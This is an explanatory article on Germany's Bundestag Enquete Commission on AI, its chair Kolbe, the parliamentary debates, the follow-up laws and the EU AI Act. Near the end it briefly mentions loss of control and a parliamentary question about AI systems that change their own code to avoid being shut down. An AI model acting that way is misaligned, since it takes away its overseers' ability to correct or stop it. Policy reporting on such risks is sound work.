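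As an example of AI's environmental harm, they said that training one very large neural network once emitted over 300 tonnes of CO2. The figure came from a technology magazine article published in summer 2019, which compared it with the lifetime emissions of five cars. The original source was probably a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. Civic Coding, a German government initiative for AI in the public interest, gives that study's result as 284 tonnes, or about five cars. The difference may come from a confusion of units, since 284 metric tonnes are about 313 American short tons. The figure was also a poor example of a single training run, because it covered an automated search that trained many versions of a model to find a good design.

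Larger models soon exceeded it. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, caused an estimated 500 tonnes of emissions. AI systems also consume electricity whenever people use them, so a country's total computing capacity is now a more useful measure. Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, in a submission to the federal digital ministry, estimate that by the end of 2028 Germany would need 0.8 gigawatts to use AI in some fields, and 5.9 gigawatts to use it in all fields and train its own leading models.

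Even a constant 0.8 gigawatts, at 350 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, would produce about 2.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year, some 8,000 times the commission's figure. This rough estimate may be too high because computers do not always run at full load and the grid is becoming cleaner, but it also leaves out cooling, which would add to the total.

The commission's other figure was 2,500 watts for the computers in a self-driving car, or 10 to 20% of the energy needed for driving. The passage in Schröder and Röspel describes this as the current state of the technology but gives no source. At an average speed of 50 kilometres an hour, the computers would use 5 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres. If efficiency improves steadily, the extra consumption of a fully automated car could fall to about 0.27 kilowatt-hours by 2050.

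The commission wanted companies to disclose the electricity and materials that AI uses over its life cycle, and it called for binding rules on recovering raw materials. The mobility group also warned of rebound effects, where people use a more efficient technology so much that the savings disappear. For example, a commuter who can sleep in a self-driving car may live much further from work.

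## What has Kolbe said about AI, and what followed the report?

Kolbe said little about AI in public for someone who chaired the commission for two years. Apart from her speech in the founding debate, the main sources are two Bundestag speeches, from December 2019 and November 2020, and a joint statement with René Röspel from May 2021. In them, she was optimistic about AI in medicine, wanted stronger works councils, and was impatient for parliament to act. She did not use any of them to take a side in the dispute over risk classes.

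### The interim debate of December 2019

The Bundestag discussed the first three interim summaries on 20 December 2019. According to the transcript of the debate, the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 138. Sitzung* (2019), Kolbe said the commission was special because it was so concrete. She thought that people who work on specific problems find it harder to treat AI as simply good or evil, and the only option she ruled out was doing nothing.

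Her main example was health. She wanted many people to volunteer their medical data for research, with safeguards, so that German developers could build good products. She also saw great opportunities in nursing care, but argued that people would accept AI there only if those receiving care could refuse it.

This was a reply to Mario Brandenburg of the FDP, who had complained that one of the interim reports contained a right to decide against AI but no right to use it. Someone who suspects an official of prejudice might want a computer to check the decision. Kolbe defended the right to refuse but did not respond to his point about a right to use AI. She also left out the health group's condition about disproportionate costs, which made her version of the right stronger than the commission's, although she may just have been short of time.

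She was less convincing on transparency. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left Party, who had chaired the project group on government, described how the commission streamed the experts' short talks, then stopped the stream and sent its guests out before members asked questions. The commission had also refused to publish the three full interim reports. Kolbe answered that it had originally decided to publish nothing and had since gone well beyond that. But the Left Party was objecting to the secrecy itself, and Kolbe's party, the SPD, was partly responsible for it. In 2018, the SPD and CDU/CSU had voted down a Green motion to hold all the meetings in public, as Lisa Brüßler reported in the Bundestag's newspaper, *Das Parlament*.

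Kolbe wanted more cooperation across party lines in the second year. She reminded members that they were not drafting party resolutions, and said that a broad consensus would make it easier for this Bundestag or the next to carry out the recommendations. Members were still far from a consensus in that debate. Jessica Tatti said that the Left Party had rejected the business group's report, and Tabea Rößner of the Greens complained that the government group had received a flood of amendments just before its deadline.

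Röspel, who spoke separately for the SPD, expected AI to eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs and create even more, a forecast Kolbe did not make.

### The handover and Kolbe's last speech as chair

Kolbe and Röspel kept the same division of labour in public. Kolbe opened the presentation on 28 September 2020 and Röspel summed up for the SPD, according to the programme in the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020). On 28 October, Kolbe handed the final report to Bundestag president Wolfgang Schäuble. The Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020) includes a photograph of Kolbe and Schäuble.

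The plenary debate followed on 5 November 2020, and Kolbe spoke first. She spent most of her speech, recorded in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung* (2020), recommending the report to one group of specialist politicians after another. She told the health specialists that the commission had largely agreed on their subject and had made specific proposals for obtaining more health data and using AI in a pandemic. She called the report "compulsory reading" for those working on the economy, because they would have to do far more if they wanted AI made in Germany.

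Kolbe said that most people's real worry was jobs. In response, she pointed to the commission's proposals for labour market research and better co-determination, which were also her party's priorities, but she did not go beyond the report.

Kolbe wanted AI that solves real problems well and deserves people's trust. She argued that such systems could also be a selling point. Many speakers from other parties shared this hope, but it depends on customers choosing a trustworthy product over one that is cheaper or more capable, and nobody in the debate offered evidence that they would.

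She mentioned regulation only as a keyword for the politicians who deal with European affairs. She did not discuss loss of control or autonomous weapons in either of her two speeches as chair. She was presenting the work of 38 people, so she had good reason to avoid subjects on which they disagreed. It is therefore hard to tell from her speeches how strictly she herself would have regulated AI.

She ended by asking the Bundestag to carry out the recommendations together and quickly. Later in the debate, every group except the AfD applauded when her party colleague Elvan Korkmaz-Emre thanked her for leading the commission.

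### What the parties said

In the debate, the parties set out their positions in the dispute over risk classes. Nadine Schön said the CDU/CSU wanted regulation to focus on the specific context of use rather than sort AI into many small classes. The FDP rejected any regulation in advance. Brandenburg compared Germany to a runner in last place who demands a speed limit for everyone else.

Korkmaz-Emre presented the SPD's dissenting opinion, which called for graduated rules. Lawmakers would first determine the risk that a use of AI poses to individuals and society, then set the requirements. She said an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon call for different treatment. Petra Sitte of the Left Party agreed that higher risks required stricter rules and thought the commission should have done more work on the question.

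Korkmaz-Emre's position was closer to Schön's than the two of them made it sound. Both started from how a system is used, and Korkmaz-Emre also warned against hasty rules. Even Stefan Sauer of the CDU, Kolbe's deputy, had said in the interim debate that the state must systematically classify the risks of machine learning. He was talking about systems used by public authorities, for which his party was evidently more willing to accept categories.

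The Greens were mainly concerned with the climate and the pandemic. Anna Christmann said her group had pushed for the chapters on both, and she hoped AI could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Her colleague Danyal Bayaz pointed to outdated data, a more basic problem that a better algorithm would not help much with. During the pandemic the government was making economic policy with insolvency data more than six months old, and some of its latest tax data dated from 2014.

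Peter Felser of the AfD warned that Europe was becoming a "digital colony" dependent on American companies and Chinese networks. Marc Jongen, also of the AfD, called for a central AI campus, a German version of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and warned that governments could use AI for surveillance, as China does.

Sitte also criticised the recommendation on autonomous weapons. She found its term, *Ächtung* ("outlawing"), much too vague and wanted the commission to call for an immediate ban. Her strongest complaint was that the majority had kept the public out for at least a year and a half. Brandenburg, who disagreed with her about most things, also thought the commission should have involved more people. He joked that after two years of discussing high tech, it had produced 800 pages of low tech, namely paper.

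Speakers spent a surprising amount of the hour on the Left Party's abstention in the commission's vote on the report. Those from the CDU/CSU and FDP treated it as a refusal to compromise. Tatti called back that her party was not obliged to agree with them on everything. She had a point, since dissent is a normal part of the procedure and every group had used it. According to Sauer, the dissenting opinions fill more than 90 pages.

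The speakers disagreed about what the AfD had done. Sauer said that the commission had "lost" both the AfD and the Left Party, but Felser said that the AfD had voted for the report. Daniela Kluckert of the FDP also said that the AfD supported it, but complained that AfD members had not written a single line in the project group she had led.

At the end Schäuble said that there were no motions to vote on and that the Bundestag had taken note of the report. It adopted none of the more than 230 recommendations. Rößner had feared something like this a year earlier, when she recalled that the report of the Internet Enquete had gone straight into a drawer.

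### Reception outside parliament

Industry and medical researchers had already welcomed the interim results. Bitkom (2019) wanted the government to start acting on them the next day, particularly those on health data. TMF (2019), an association for networked medical research, called for quick talks on applying data protection uniformly across Germany. Both organisations had an interest in this advice because it would give their members easier access to data.

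Critics of the final report cared more about AI's effects on public debate and freedom. In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, the journalist Julia Hoffmann (2020) discussed programs that write news articles and algorithms that influence what people read. According to the article's introduction, the commission found no convincing answers to the questions these raise. This is a little harsh, since the commission did want publishers to label AI-generated texts, though a label only shows readers where a text came from and doesn't help journalists whose employers no longer need them. The title of a commentary on the report in a business computing journal, *Ist die künstliche Intelligenz (KI) ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie*, raises the question of whether AI is a Trojan horse for democracy and personal freedom.

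### What German lawmakers took up

The best-documented effect is on works councils. In May 2021 Kolbe and Röspel welcomed a works council modernisation law (the Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz) and wrote in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Betriebsräte* (2021) that the law took up "first recommendations" of the commission. A works council that has to assess an AI system can now call in an expert without first proving it needs one. The law also makes clear that the council has a say in the guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals when an AI system makes the selection. The council can therefore negotiate over the criteria software uses to preselect applicants.

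Kolbe and Röspel thought works councils should also be able to monitor an AI system after its introduction and prevent discriminatory results, and they blamed the CDU/CSU for blocking this. A power to prevent discriminatory results is more specific than the continuing involvement the commission had recommended. This is the clearest case of Kolbe endorsing a demand that went further than the commission's advice. She did so together with Röspel and on behalf of their party, so the statement does not show whose idea it was.

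Even here the commission was only one influence. In 2018, before the commission existed, the coalition had agreed to another part of the law, a stronger right for works councils to propose training. The provisions on experts and on selection by AI are better evidence of the commission's influence.

In the final debate, Hansjörg Durz of the CSU cited two more laws as proof that the coalition was already carrying out recommendations. One was a reform of the Network Enforcement Act, Germany's law on illegal content on social media. The commission had wanted platforms to open their data to researchers, and Durz promised that the coalition would try to add a clause on research, which it did in 2021. The other was a reform of competition law aimed at large technology companies. The government had approved that bill in September 2020, before the final report came out, so the commission supported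 the policy but probably did not cause it.

The same caution applies to the federal government's AI strategy. The government published an updated version in December 2020, five weeks after the handover, and raised planned spending up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion. But the coalition had agreed on the extra money in June, as part of its economic response to the pandemic. The government had also told parliament in a printed answer that it would probably revise the strategy in 2020, starting with a review of its own progress.

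The interim summaries appeared early enough to affect the new strategy, as Christmann and her colleagues had urged in a written question in March 2020. However, many of the recommendations, such as more research and more help for small companies, were already common in German AI policy, so finding them in the new strategy would not show that the government took them from the commission.

### The EU AI Act

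The most important AI law in Germany today is the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. The Act grew out of the same White Paper that the Enquete Commission had used as the starting point for its advice on risk. Similarities between the Act and the German report may therefore come from that shared source, and they aren't evidence that the report influenced the Act.

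The Act's risk classes mostly follow the position of the side that lost the debate in Berlin. The Act bans some practices outright, such as certain forms of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses. That list includes assessing who is entitled to a welfare benefit, for example, but not recommending music. Chatbots and deepfakes must meet transparency requirements, and most other systems have few obligations or none.

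But the list consists largely of uses, which is what Schön's party had asked lawmakers to look at. The Act also allows exceptions. If a listed system performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, and poses no significant risk, its provider can avoid the strict requirements by documenting why. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. This is a reasonable compromise between the two camps in the Enquete Commission, because companies can look up their likely duties in advance and harmless systems can still be exempted. Its weakness is that providers make the first assessment of their own products.

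The Act's system of supervision is close to the Enquete Commission's advice to rely on experienced sector authorities. Authorities that already check medical devices or machinery are also responsible for the AI in them, and financial regulators supervise much of the AI that banks use. But sector authorities alone could not cover uses that have no obvious regulator, such as software for selecting job applicants. The federal government's implementing bill of 2026 gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks.

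Germany has been slow to put the Act into practice and missed the August 2025 deadline for member states to name their authorities. The Greens introduced a motion to speed this up, and the Bundestag's digital committee reported on it in June 2026 (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht*, 2026).

Meanwhile the European Commission had proposed to loosen and delay parts of the Act in a package called the "AI omnibus". Another motion in the Bundestag called on the German government to oppose any loosening. In committee the CDU/CSU, AfD and SPD voted to reject the motion, against the Greens and the Left Party. The SPD had argued for graduated regulation in 2020, but its vote is weak evidence that it has changed its mind, because it now governs with the CDU/CSU and governing parties routinely vote down opposition motions.

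The biggest difference concerns general-purpose models. The Act requires their providers to supply technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce these risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The Enquete Commission's official summary proposes nothing like this. The commission's members tied every special duty to a particular use, whereas these duties apply to a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, names loss of control as a risk that providers of the most capable models should assess. That month, the German government answered the parliamentary question about AI systems that change their own code to avoid being shut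 down.
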